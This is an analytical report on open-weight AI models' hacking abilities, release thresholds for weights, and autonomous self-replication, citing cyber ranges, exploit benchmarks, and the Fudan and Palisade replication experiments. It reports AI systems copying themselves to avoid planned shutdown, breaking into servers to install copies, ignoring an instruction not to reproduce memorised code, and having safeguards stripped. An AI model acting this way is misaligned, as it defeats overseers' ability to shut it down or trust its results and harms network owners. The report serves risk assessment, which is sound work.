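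ExploitGym, a larger test with 898 flaws, still separates the strongest models. The Insider's *OpenAI выпустила ИИ-модель для кибербезопасности GPT-6 Cyber* reports that Astra scored 42.4 percent and that GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra that OpenAI trained for security research, scored 48.5 percent. The test's makers told Epoch AI that only 60 to 70 percent of the flaws can lead to code execution, so 48.5 percent is about three-quarters of the highest possible score. But ExploitGym's standard setting switches off protections that real attackers would face.

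### The Last Ones

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a practice network called "The Last Ones" to test whether AI models can carry out a whole attack. It has about 20 machines, and a model has to complete 32 steps to take it over. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network, so the test doesn't cover how an attacker would get in.

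AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended company networks once it had access. It could not finish a second network modelled on industrial equipment, but it did so in three of ten attempts in a later AISI test cited by Epoch AI.

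Kimi K3 was the first open-weight model reported to have finished The Last Ones. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) tested the model in July, shortly before Moonshot AI was due to publish the weights. It averaged 17 of the 32 steps and finished one run in ten. GLM-5.2 averaged 11 steps, and the leading American models, which the two institutes didn't name, averaged 28.5.

| Model | Weights | ExploitBench: flaws with code execution | The Last Ones: average steps | The Last Ones: runs finished |
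|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Closed | Not reported | 16 | None |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Closed | 18 of 41 | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| Leading American models, July 2026 | Closed | 20 of 41, on average | 28.5 | 6 or 7 of 10 for the best |
| GPT-6 Astra | Closed | Perfect score | Not reported | Not reported |
| Kimi K3 | Open | 0 of 41 | 17 | 1 of 10 |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | 0 of 41 | 11 | None reported |
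| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Open | Not reported | Fewer than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | None reported |

Ten runs give only a rough estimate of a model's success rate. If a model finishes once in ten attempts, the 95 percent confidence interval for its true rate runs from about 0.3 percent to 45 percent. The averages are better evidence that Kimi K3 is ahead of GLM-5.2 and well behind the best closed models.

A second evaluator, Irregular, saw a similar pattern. Its *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes Kimi K3 as much more reliable over long attacks than GLM-5.2, which had solved none of the challenges in the same set. Kimi K3 produced no verified solutions on Irregular's harder set.

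Open models do better on short tasks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares models on 70 tasks that each test a specific skill. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which are four months older, and DeepSeek V4-Pro did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which is five months older. CAISI (2026) also found that GLM-5.2 was about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6. By June 2026, the public could therefore download a model that performed about as well on these tasks as GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity.

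The open models were also cheaper. AISI put the cost of a full-length run on its practice networks at about $85 for Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI made no special effort to maximize the open models' performance, and thinks its results slightly underestimate their capabilities.

It is uncertain why Kimi K3 is so much weaker at exploits than at general tasks. A White House science adviser accused Moonshot AI of training it on the outputs of an Anthropic model. The Decoder suggests that this could explain the gap, because Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so few answers to them would have reached the training data. This explanation is unproven, but if it is right, the safeguards on closed models also slow the spread of hacking skills to open ones.

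### Why whole attacks can become feasible quickly

Suppose an attack has 32 steps, each of them necessary, and a model has the same chance of success at every step regardless of what happened before. Its chance of completing the attack is the chance of completing one step, multiplied by itself 32 times:

0.90³² ≈ 3 percent

0.95³² ≈ 19 percent

0.98³² ≈ 52 percent

If an attack takes 30 independent steps and all of them must succeed, raising a model's success rate on each step from 95 to 98 percent raises the share of attacks it completes from about a fifth to about half. The improvement on each step would be hard to notice in a test of single skills. This is one reason a developer can't assume that a model with a low completion rate is years away from a high one.

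Real steps are not independent, and the results from The Last Ones suggest this too. If steps were independent and equally hard, and a run ended at the first failure, Kimi K3's average of 17 steps would mean succeeding at each step about 96 percent of the time and finishing a quarter of its runs. It finished a tenth. Mythos Preview, which averaged 22 steps, would have finished 46 percent of its runs, but it finished 30 percent. Opus 4.6 would have finished about 22 percent, but it finished none. Each difference could be chance, but all three models finished fewer runs than this calculation predicts.

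The likely reason is that some steps are much harder than others, so a model repeatedly gets stuck in the same place. In AISI's testing, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI couldn't tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked a particular hacking skill or couldn't sustain such a long task. In either case, an improvement that gets a model past one obstacle could let it complete several more steps, so progress could come in jumps.

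The steps are also not independent because a model can retry a step, and each retry uses some of the 100 million tokens AISI allows per run (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word). Mythos Preview was still making progress as it approached this limit, and AISI expects it would get further with more tokens. An attacker could therefore raise the same model's success rate by paying for more tokens.

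On a defended network, a mistake at one step can ruin all the later ones, and a test without defenders can't measure this effect. Suppose a model has a 98 percent chance of succeeding at each step of a 32-step attack. Without defenders, its chance of completing the attack is about 52 percent. If each step also carries a 3 percent risk that someone will notice the model and shut it out, its chance of getting through a step falls to 0.98 × 0.97, or about 95 percent, and its chance of completing the attack falls to about 20 percent.

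Even a low completion rate may be enough for a criminal who doesn't care which company they break into. With a one-in-ten chance at each of seven similar networks, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.9⁷, or about 52 percent.

### Tests against defended targets

The Last Ones has no active defenders or security tools, and a model isn't penalized for setting off alerts. Its builders also made sure a route to the goal exists, which an attacker on a real network can't count on. In its report on Mythos Preview, AISI said that undefended networks would soon be too easy to distinguish between the best models, and that it would build networks with monitoring and live responses to intrusions. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) describes such experiments, in which one AI agent attacks a network and another defends it. An AI defender makes the test more realistic, though it may behave very differently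 from a company's security staff.

The strongest public claims about defended targets come from developers, and they concern software more than organisations. CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* reports Anthropic's announcement that Mythos Preview had found and exploited zero-days in every major operating system and web browser. OpenAI rated Astra Critical for similar reasons. In OpenAI's tests, which outside readers can't repeat, Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and used them to take over the computer running it. It also went from an ordinary user account to full control of a hardened operating system.

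This evidence is relevant to the part of OpenAI's Critical definition that covers zero-days in many hardened systems, though it is debatable whether the systems OpenAI described amount to "many". OpenAI's announcement includes no result for a complete attack on a defended organisation, but the definition doesn't require one, because either capability is enough.

OpenAI has since published larger numbers. According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, its researchers used GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI released in November, to find 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla, the browser's developer, classed as high severity. They also developed working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. Mozilla has begun to release fixes, which gives the Firefox figure some outside support. International Business Times' *OpenAI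 Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* notes that independent verification is still limited.

"Hardened" can describe either secure software or a network guarded by a security team. The team might notice a week of probing that a browser's protections wouldn't detect. A model could therefore be excellent at breaking secure software and still get caught inside a company, and the public results can't show how often that would happen.

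### Which ability should a release threshold name?

The ability to find software flaws is a poor basis for a threshold. Earlier models were already good at it, and the number of flaws a model finds depends on how much its user spends on the search. Defenders also have the most to gain from it. Such a threshold would restrict open models for an ability that people already have and often use for good.

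Building exploits is a much better choice. ExploitBench shows that programs can measure this ability without human judgment, and the gap between open and closed models was still wide in July 2026. Epoch AI thinks that if skills like those of Mythos Preview became widely available, people would have to repair flaws much faster to prevent a big rise in successful attacks. However, Lee and Brumley point out that security teams need the same skill to decide which flaws to repair first. OpenAI offers it to vetted teams through a restricted programme, which would meet part of that need without public weights, but small organisations might not get in.

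Kimi K3's results show why a threshold shouldn't cover only exploits. The model never achieved code execution on ExploitBench, but it once took over the entire test network in The Last Ones, presumably because the weaknesses planted there were easier to exploit than those of a modern browser. Many hospitals and small firms may have weaknesses more like that network's than Chrome's. Long intrusions are also the attacks that a closed model's developer has the best chance of stopping.

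Completing an intrusion into an undefended network at least once is too low a threshold, because Kimi K3 has already done it. A threshold of five successful runs in ten would separate Kimi K3 from the best American models, which succeeded in six or seven. But tests on undefended networks are still a poor guide to harm.

A developer could therefore set two conditions and withhold the weights if a model met either:

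1. It achieves code execution on at least half of a private set of flaws in hardened software, all of which became public after its training ended.
2. It takes over a monitored practice network in at least five of ten attempts.

Developers could start using the first condition now if they kept renewing the set with recent flaws, since older ones can end up in training data, as OpenAI feared with Astra. The second condition needs a monitored network that several developers accept as a fair test. Both conditions are stricter about evidence than OpenAI's wording, because "half" and "five of ten" are less open to interpretation than "many" and "reasonably".

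Choosing the numbers would still require a judgment about how much risk to accept. As with biology, testers would also have to use the model in the form an attacker would. The rule would have to set a token limit in advance, because a model that fails with 100 million tokens might pass with 500 million, and anyone who downloads the weights can decide how long to let it run.

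## GLM-5.3 as a test of the cyber threshold

In August 2026, Z.ai released GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that came close to Claude Mythos Preview at building exploits. Its release is the closest test so far of the claim that such a model is too dangerous to publish. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, it warned that the fallout for economies, public safety and national security "could be severe" if the ability spread beyond people committed to using it safely. The podcast host Rob Wiblin said it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got hold of the model. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), the AI researcher Nathan Lambert quotes both statements as examples of exaggerated language.

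### The two-week delay

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August but held back the weights for about two weeks because of the model's hacking ability. According to Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, the model has the same base as GLM-5.2, published in June, and every gain came from post-training, which is further training of an existing model. Axios reported that Z.ai had the model practise cyber tasks in controlled environments, but the company wrote that the model's cyber ability "developed faster than we expected". In two months, the score on ExploitBench, the test of attacks on Chrome's V8 engine, rose from 24.4 to 54.4 percent.

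A threshold for open weights has to allow for what further training could add. GLM-5.3 is GLM-5.2 with more training. A developer that tested GLM-5.2 in June would have found it weak at exploits and might have judged its weights safe to publish for that reason. Few outsiders have Z.ai's training environments or computing budget, but another large laboratory or a government might.

KrASIA reports that during the delay, Z.ai planned more security checks and stronger safeguards, and limited the most sensitive functions to selected partners and verified users. The company presented the release as help for defenders, writing that an open world "must also have an open shield". It also said that its GLM models had found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or high in severity. The two-week delay gave the partners a little time to look for more flaws. But Z.ai acknowledged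 that it couldn't control what people did with the weights once they were public. Fasano and colleagues tested the published model for Anthropic and found its safeguards easy to bypass or remove.

The delay also applied only to the larger model. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Z.ai had published the weights of the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash but not yet those of the larger model. Anthropic later gave Flash public information about two known flaws, one of them in Chrome. Flash combined them into an exploit in eight hours, with 20 minutes of human attention, at a cost of $20.40.

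*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* also reports a warning from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. On 17 August, he linked to Z.ai's launch page and wrote that open models which rival the best closed ones at hacking would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". His prediction is weaker than Wiblin's, since an acceleration could mean many more ordinary break-ins without any disaster. The warning came weeks after agents running on OpenAI's closed models had broken into Hugging Face.

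### How close it came to Mythos Preview

Fasano and colleagues ran GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview on ExploitBench. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 produced a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts (12 percent) and Mythos Preview in 56 (14 percent). The difference could easily be due to chance.

In Anthropic's Binary Exploitation test, a model has to take full control of what a program does next. GLM-5.3 succeeded on 4 percent of the tasks and Mythos Preview on 6 percent. Two other open models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, scored zero, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*.

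The model also found flaws that nobody had described to it. In one session, it worked for about a day with less than an hour of a researcher's attention. It found several previously unknown flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine and combined them into a web page that could read any file on a visitor's computer.

Anthropic sells closed models, so it gains if a cheap open competitor looks dangerous. But CAISI, the US government's testing centre, reached a broadly similar view. On 17 September, it called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model released so far, and estimated that the model was about four months behind the leading US systems.

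The security firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on longer attacks, using thirteen scenarios based on real incidents. The scenarios require a model to choose a route, coordinate steps that depend on each other and recover from failures. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* reports that the model completed three of them at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model. In a separate assessment with different scenarios, GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*.

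| Test and tester | What counts | GLM-5.3 | Closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym, Z.ai | Triggering a described flaw | 84.5% | Claude Fable 5: 83.8%; GPT-5.6 Sol: 83.6% |
| ExploitBench, Z.ai | Average share of milestones reached | 54.4% | Claude Fable 5: 78.0%; GPT-5.6 Sol: 76.5% |
| ExploitGym, Z.ai, six-hour limit | Working exploits | 130 of 869 | Claude Fable 5: 247; GPT-5.6 Sol: 293 |
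| ExploitBench, Anthropic | Attempts that end in a complete exploit | 50 of 410 | Mythos Preview: 56 of 410 |
| Binary Exploitation, Anthropic | Full control of a program | 4% | Mythos Preview: 6% |
| Attack scenarios, Irregular | Scenarios completed at least once | 3 of 13 | GPT-6 Astra: 9 of 10, on a different set |

### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement comes from comparing GLM-5.3 with different models. Anthropic compared it with Mythos Preview, a model from April. Z.ai compared it with Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which are newer, and GLM-5.3 was well behind both at building exploits. GLM-5.3 could match the best closed model from the spring and still be far behind the ones from the summer.

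GLM-5.3 also looks weaker the closer a test comes to a whole attack. It ties the best models at triggering a flaw that someone has described, reaches less than half of GPT-5.6 Sol's total on ExploitGym, and completes under a quarter of Irregular's scenarios. The differences between tasks may also explain why estimates of its lag vary. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for Epoch AI, combines several tests into an index and puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind closed models, while CAISI puts it four months behind.

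CAISI's estimate of four months goes back from Z.ai's announcement to mid-April, just after Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview, so by that estimate an open model had reached roughly the level that people warned about. Barry's estimate of six or seven months goes back to January or February, when no such model had been announced, so by that estimate it probably hadn't. CAISI's comparison included US systems that only vetted users could reach, which would tend to lengthen the gap, yet its estimate is the shorter one. The difference therefore probably lies in which tests each used and how much weight each test got.

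Release dates can also give a misleading measure of the gap in ability. *GLM-5.3*, a post in Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, argues that OpenAI and Anthropic often keep a model for months before releasing it, while Z.ai probably needs only days. Suppose an American company holds a finished model for three months before releasing it, and a Chinese company publishes an equally capable one four months after that release, having held it for two weeks. The Chinese company was six and a half months behind in ability. But for a hospital trying to repair its systems, the relevant gap is the four months between releases.

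Irregular also found that GLM-5.3 often drew on code it remembered from training when finding flaws that Irregular had planted in open-source programs. The model did this in roughly 80 percent of the successful runs that Irregular examined. A model that remembers the original program can compare it with the altered version to find the planted flaw. This doesn't work on a real undiscovered flaw, because the remembered version contains the flaw too. High scores on planted flaws may therefore overstate how well a model finds real ones. When Irregular forbade GLM-5.3 to reproduce code from memory, it repeatedly did so anyway. Closed models have also used remembered code in such tests.

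Memory doesn't undermine Irregular's three completed scenarios, which were a different test. Nor can it easily explain the unknown browser flaws in Anthropic's session.

The near-tie on ExploitBench does not show how many different flaws GLM-5.3 can exploit. The test has 41 flaws, so 410 attempts would be ten for each. GLM-5.3's 50 successes could mean that it exploited five flaws every time and the rest never, or that it exploited all 41 about once. An attacker who needs one reliable exploit would prefer a model with the first pattern, while one who wants to attack many different products would prefer the second. A rule against releasing models that exploit half of the flaws would need successes to be counted for each flaw, with a fixed number of attempts. It might also be too lenient, since it would have allowed the release of Mythos Preview, which succeeded on only 18 of the 41 flaws in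 Lee and Brumley's original test.

### Attacks before the update arrives

The most worrying demonstration with GLM-5.3 came from Epoch AI. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) studied the patch gap, the period between a developer publishing a fix and users receiving it. Mozilla puts security fixes into Firefox's public source code before it ships them. It describes them as ordinary improvements so that attackers won't notice them (KIberblick, *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits*, 2026).

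Ament and colleagues gave GLM-5.3 a version of Firefox, some simple tools and the information that was public on the day that version was released. They told it to look for fixes that hadn't reached users, then let it work alone. The model identified the changes that concerned security, worked out what flaw each one repaired and tried to build an attack. The goal was a web page that would steal a file from anyone who opened it in Firefox, even if they didn't click or download anything.

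The model succeeded against all six versions that were current between 17 September and 26 October. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing. The model had up to 48 hours for each attack, and its fastest success took 12 hours.

The six successes are weaker evidence than six separate discoveries would be. On the most recent versions, every attack also needed a second, unpublished flaw to get around Firefox's remaining protections. Ament and colleagues reported that flaw to Mozilla, and Firefox 159 fixed it on 27 October, which should make similar attacks harder. They spent more than $100,000 in total on the Firefox work, including preparing a realistic test environment. Someone starting from nothing would have to pay for some of that preparation.

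Similar attacks on Chrome failed after about the same spending. They might have succeeded with better prompts or a stronger open model. Ament and colleagues name one candidate, Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights were due in early November. They make no claim about whether open models will help attackers more than defenders overall.

Judging by the Firefox result, GLM-5.3 seems to meet one version of OpenAI's High level, which is automatically finding and exploiting "operationally relevant" flaws. The Critical level counts zero-days, so it misses flaws that Mozilla had just fixed but users couldn't yet patch. An attacker could use these flaws much as they would use a zero-day.

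Ament and colleagues used GLM-5.3 through paid services, including Z.ai's own, without needing to download the weights. None of the services blocked the work, though a well-monitored one might have. But once the weights are public, a customer turned away by one company can go to another or run the model privately on rented machines.

Tom's Hardware doubts that ordinary criminals can afford to run GLM-5.3. It estimates that generating 100 million tokens on eight rented high-end chips would take eleven and a half days and cost $8,422. That assumes the chips handle one request at a time, but they can handle many at once, which lowers the cost of each. The thousand-dollar attacks on Firefox are better evidence of what an attacker would pay. Hardware costs probably keep teenagers from running the full model at home, but not criminal groups with an income.

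### October's disclosures

Between 16 and 23 October, five serious security problems became public in one week, and people in the field began to speak of "Black October". Hacktron's *PHP2Shell & October's critical CVEs, two weeks on* reviews what came of them. (Hacktron is a security company.)

PHP2Shell, a pair of flaws in the programming language PHP, got the most attention. PHP runs on almost 70 percent of websites, by Cloudflare's count. The flaws could let an attacker run code on a server without logging in, and PHP's developers rated both 9.2 out of 10 for severity, according to GitLab's *PHP2Shell* (2026). The other problems were a flaw in Google's Brotli compression software, four flaws in Plex Media Server, a maximum-severity flaw in GitLab's software, and eight compromised keys at eMudhra, a company that certifies websites as genuine.

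CNews' *Positive Technologies представила ноябрьский дайджест трендовых уязвимостей* (2026) reports that Cloudflare saw tens of thousands of attempts to use PHP2Shell within 45 minutes of its disclosure and hundreds of thousands within two hours. The figures don't measure how many attempts succeeded. A PHP2Shell exploit has to fit the server it attacks, so one written for one server rarely works on another. When Hacktron wrote its review, the security company Wiz hadn't seen any complete successes in its own data.

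The research group Dream found that someone had used PHP2Shell and a second flaw to take full control of 24 firewalls in the United States, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea. Two belonged to an organisation affiliated with the US government. Attackers also installed cryptocurrency-mining programs on Plex servers. Nobody had publicly reported attacks through the maximum-severity GitLab flaw or confirmed misuse of the eMudhra keys. In November, the security company Check Point reported PHP2Shell attacks on organisations in several countries.

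On 29 October, news broke that the cryptocurrency exchange Binance had paused withdrawals because hackers were suspected of stealing billions. Lambert mentions the case but gives it little weight because cryptocurrency firms suffered large thefts long before AI could help hackers carry them out.

### "More or less fine"

Shortly before these disclosures, Lambert had written that if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos as an open model in April, the world would have been "more or less fine". He expected more security incidents, but thought the result would look like an acceleration rather than a sudden change in the level of risk. As evidence, he argued that GLM-5.3 had crossed the same threshold and that there was little public sign of change, although its weights had been public for over a month. He thought that people who feared open weights had in effect made a testable prediction,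 and that it was about to be proved wrong.

He had earlier sounded more worried about hacking. His Interconnects post *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, written after the April announcement, calls an open model at that level a harder case than earlier scares, because the danger to computer systems was more real than the hypothetical risks people had raised about GPT-4.

After the October disclosures, Lambert partly retreated, writing on 30 October that he largely stood by the claim but was "nervous about it", and that he wasn't a cybersecurity expert. He now doubted that "fine" was the right word for an expensive, forced change in how the whole industry maintains its software. He also gave more credit to people in AI safety who had predicted instability without predicting collapse. Mowshowitz had written in April that Mythos would give attackers zero-days for nearly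 all software and that "it would be chaos". Lambert considers this closer to reasonable, and says the chaos has so far affected only people who run large digital products.

He still thinks finding a flaw is only one part of doing harm. The attacker in Epoch AI's experiment, for example, would also have had to get people to visit the malicious page. He reads reports that emergency security teams are under strain as a sign that the system is working, because more people are making repairs. That reading is generous, since a strained team may be coping today but have no capacity for the next emergency.

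Some of Lambert's critics objected that the AI companies and researchers he had in mind never predicted a "true disaster". He replied that what matters is how people hear such warnings, and that the US government had come to see Mythos as a cyber weapon. His reply is a fair complaint about rhetoric, but it doesn't help test the prediction. Neither Anthropic's "severe" fallout nor Wiblin's "disaster" came with a date or size, so no number of weeks without serious harm could prove either wrong.

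A more serious problem with using GLM-5.3 to judge an open Mythos is that defenders had already spent over four months searching for flaws with Mythos Preview when Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public in April but gave access to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. If Mythos Preview's weights had become public in April, attackers would have had the same tool on the day the search began. The restriction, which Lambert thinks mattered little, may partly explain the calm in September.

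### What open weights can and cannot be blamed for

PHP2Shell is poor evidence against open models. Companies found the flaws behind it with closed models, and the leak and attempted attack that followed could also have happened if nobody had ever published a model's weights. Sundararajan writes in *Black October* that the AI firm Calif discovered the flaws with OpenAI's most advanced models, while Wiz found them with models it had built for its own use. Researchers had suspected since 2004 that such an attack might be possible, but couldn't make one work. Details of the exploit leaked before PHP had a fix ready. Amazon recorded an attempted attack on 17 October, four days before the public announcement, and couldn't tell how the attacker had learned enough so soon.

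Open models may have helped people exploit the flaws after that, but the evidence is limited. Dream found signs of AI-assisted tools on the machines of whoever attacked the 24 firewalls, but no direct evidence that AI had written the exploit. Hacktron timed various models adapting a PHP2Shell exploit to a new target. The leading closed models did it within hours, and the open models it tested failed. So an attacker who needed AI for this step would have been better off with a closed model, if they could get past its safeguards. Hacktron expects the gap between open and closed models to narrow.

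An earlier case also isn't part of the trial. In August, Dream found that attackers had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. Dream announced this the week Z.ai unveiled GLM-5.3, before the weights were public, so the attackers can't have been running a downloaded copy of the model.

The main change attributable to open weights is that anyone can now get a model that builds a working browser attack for about $1,000, either through one of several providers or on their own machines. It is not known whether criminals have used a model this way, partly because someone whose files were stolen by an ordinary-looking web page might never find out.

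The same skill could have spread without GLM-5.3. Uren (2026) argued in June, in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, that the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) no longer believed anyone could keep powerful hacking tools away from malicious users. If he is right, holding back GLM-5.3 would have given defenders some extra months but wouldn't have permanently kept the skill from attackers. Those months can still be valuable when thousands of known flaws remain unrepaired.

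### Why a few months settle little

From late August to 18 November is about twelve weeks. If the release had raised the yearly chance of a disastrous cyberattack from 2 percent to 10 percent, the chance of twelve weeks without one would still be about 98 percent, compared with more than 99 percent if nothing had changed. The absence of a disaster is therefore almost no evidence about which is true. Even if the release had raised the yearly chance to 50 percent, the chance of twelve weeks without one would be about 85 percent. Someone who initially thought 2 percent and 50 percent were equally plausible should now give the higher figure a probability of 46 percent.

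Ordinary attacks are common enough to count within a few months, but their causes are hard to separate. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra within days of GLM-5.3's weights becoming public. Companies were also using closed models to search for software flaws on a huge scale, and every repair they published gave attackers a hint about the flaw it fixed. A rise in attacks this autumn could come from any of these releases or repairs. Any rise could also take months to appear, since criminals need time to build a new model into their tools and victims often discover intrusions late.

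The attackers' machines may offer better evidence. Dream saw enough of the firewall attacker's infrastructure to recognise AI-assisted tools. If investigators routinely recorded which models such tools used, a year of cases could show whether attackers prefer models they can download.

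## Autonomous replication

Someone who downloads a model to attack computers still has to run it, pay for the hardware it runs on and restart it when something breaks. A model capable of autonomous replication could do all of this itself, and its copies might spread from machine to machine without anyone controlling them. Greenblatt would stop open release once models have this ability, although he would accept the open release of models that help novices make biological weapons.

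### The parts of the ability

Autonomous replication is a model's ability to run copies of itself, pay for them and keep them running without human help. It has four parts:

- obtaining the weights, by copying, stealing or downloading them
- obtaining computers, or the money to rent them
- installing a working copy, which needs the weights, the software that runs them and a harness (the program through which a model issues commands)
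- persisting when machines fail or people try to shut the copies down

A computer worm also copies itself, but it follows fixed instructions, so it stops spreading once people repair the flaws it uses, whereas a model could look for another flaw. Someone could write a worm that carries a model's weights, but the model's spread would then depend on the programmer's skill rather than its own.

A company that runs ten thousand copies of a model on rented servers isn't an example of autonomous replication, because its staff pay the bills and fix what breaks. It would be if the staff left and the copies kept paying the bills and making repairs. Even if a person launches the first copy on purpose, whatever the model does without further help still counts as autonomous.

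### From METR's tasks to rogue replication

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests what AI models can do on their own, coined the term "autonomous replication and adaptation". Its definition required a model to copy itself, earn money and spend that money on more computing power. In one of its early tasks, a model had to get into an Amazon cloud account, start a server and install GPT-J, an older open-weight model. OpenAI and Google DeepMind later set similar tasks with another open model, Mistral 7B, according to *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai et al., 2025). In all these tasks, the tested model installed a different and usually weaker one, which probably couldn't have continued the process.

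In November 2024, METR described a threat it called rogue replication, in which AI agents acquire resources and evade shutdown. A model that copies itself once, and whose copy is shut down as soon as an administrator becomes suspicious, would pass most of the early tasks but would not meet this definition.

Developers' safety frameworks have since given replication less weight. OpenAI's original framework treated self-replication with minimal human instruction as a critical risk. The second version moved replication to a research category, so it no longer affects releases (Air, Volkov and colleagues, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, 2026). Anthropic at first required stricter safeguards for a model that could replicate. In 2024 it made this ability a "checkpoint" that did not require those safeguards, and in 2026 it dropped replication from the relevant thresholds.

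A developer using OpenAI's current categories could therefore still publish the weights of a model it found to replicate well, unless the model also crossed another threshold. Some such models would cross the hacking threshold, since breaking into servers is one way to get computers, but a model that rents its servers legally would not.

### Testing the parts separately

In April 2025, AISI published RepliBench, a benchmark of 20 task families covering the parts of replication, such as passing banks' identity checks or buying computing power from a cloud company. The best model at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a more than 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 families.

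Ten attempts make this a generous standard. A model that succeeds only 7 percent of the time on each try has a chance of

1 − 0.93¹⁰ ≈ 52 percent

of succeeding at least once in ten. That may be good enough for a step a copy can quietly repeat, such as fixing a faulty installation. It is much less useful for an identity check, where a few failures could get the account blocked.

Scores have risen quickly on the 11 of 20 RepliBench evaluations that AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* tracks. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 percent of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60 percent of the time. The top models were good at obtaining computing power and money, but they struggled to install copies and keep access to the machines.

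A model with a 60 percent chance at each of the four parts would have only about a 13 percent chance (0.6⁴) of completing the whole process in one go. AISI also simplified the tasks, and judged that models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where they would have to complete the steps in order without anyone noticing.

### The Fudan experiments

A team at Fudan University in Shanghai tested the whole replication process. In December 2024, they reported in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (Pan, Dai et al., 2024) that two open-weight models could already replicate themselves. Each model ran in a harness that prompted it to plan three steps ahead. The researchers told it to replicate itself "as a running instance on the local device" and then did not intervene. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B succeeded in nine of ten trials and Meta's Llama 3.1 70B in five.

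In one failed trial, a system shut down the server running its own model while trying to stop another program that might have been blocking its copy. In some trials, the Llama system failed because it did not account for the copy's need for a running model and set up a dummy server instead.

"On the local device" means the copy ran on the same computer as the original. The team's larger study, published in March 2025, used a separate virtual machine as the target and tested 32 systems, all built on models that anyone could download. Eleven succeeded at least once in ten trials. The best two succeeded seven times, and a model with 14 billion parameters, small enough for a personal computer, succeeded three times.

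The main weakness of these experiments is how much the researchers supplied. In the 2025 study, they gave each system the login details for a service that would allocate it a machine with a suitable chip. The folder it had to copy already contained scripts for starting the model. The researchers left some necessary software off the installation list, so the system had to work out what was missing. But most of the task was copying a working installation to another machine and starting it, which is ordinary work for a model that can use a command line. No system had to find a machine, earn money or hide.

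The 2024 team also reported that a system had avoided shutdown by replicating. However, the researchers had added code that detected the shutdown signal and sent the system the instruction "Do self-replication before being killed", so people supplied both the idea and the timing. In a more troubling scenario from the 2025 study, a system working on an unrelated task came across a plan to shut it down, and in some trials it copied itself without any explicit instruction.

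Whether these models crossed a red line depends on how the line is defined. They could start a copy of themselves on a machine they already had access to, which small open models could do by 2024. METR's definition requires much more. If the Fudan definition is the threshold, open models crossed it before anyone measured it, and it is a poor indicator of danger.

Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, compared the 2025 Fudan study with RepliBench. They counted the first as evidence that models can replicate and the second as evidence that they can't, gave both the same marks for quality, and rated the overall case "speculative". In their scheme, that label means the evidence conflicts and doesn't measure how likely replication is. The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because models could be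 good at installing a copy on a machine someone has given them and still fail to get or keep a machine on their own.

### Breaking into the next machine

Air and colleagues at Palisade Research tested whether an agent could copy a model to a server it had not been given access to. They gave the agent the address of a server with a security flaw and told it to break in and install a working copy of a model. The agent had to find the flaw and choose how to exploit it. A run counted as a success if the new copy answered requests.

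The open-weight model Qwen3.6-27B did this in 16 of 48 runs (33 percent), using a single rented chip. The larger Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 19 percent of runs. Both figures exclude runs in which the model refused, as the larger model did 62 percent of the time. Excluding refusals makes sense for open-weight models because users can remove them.

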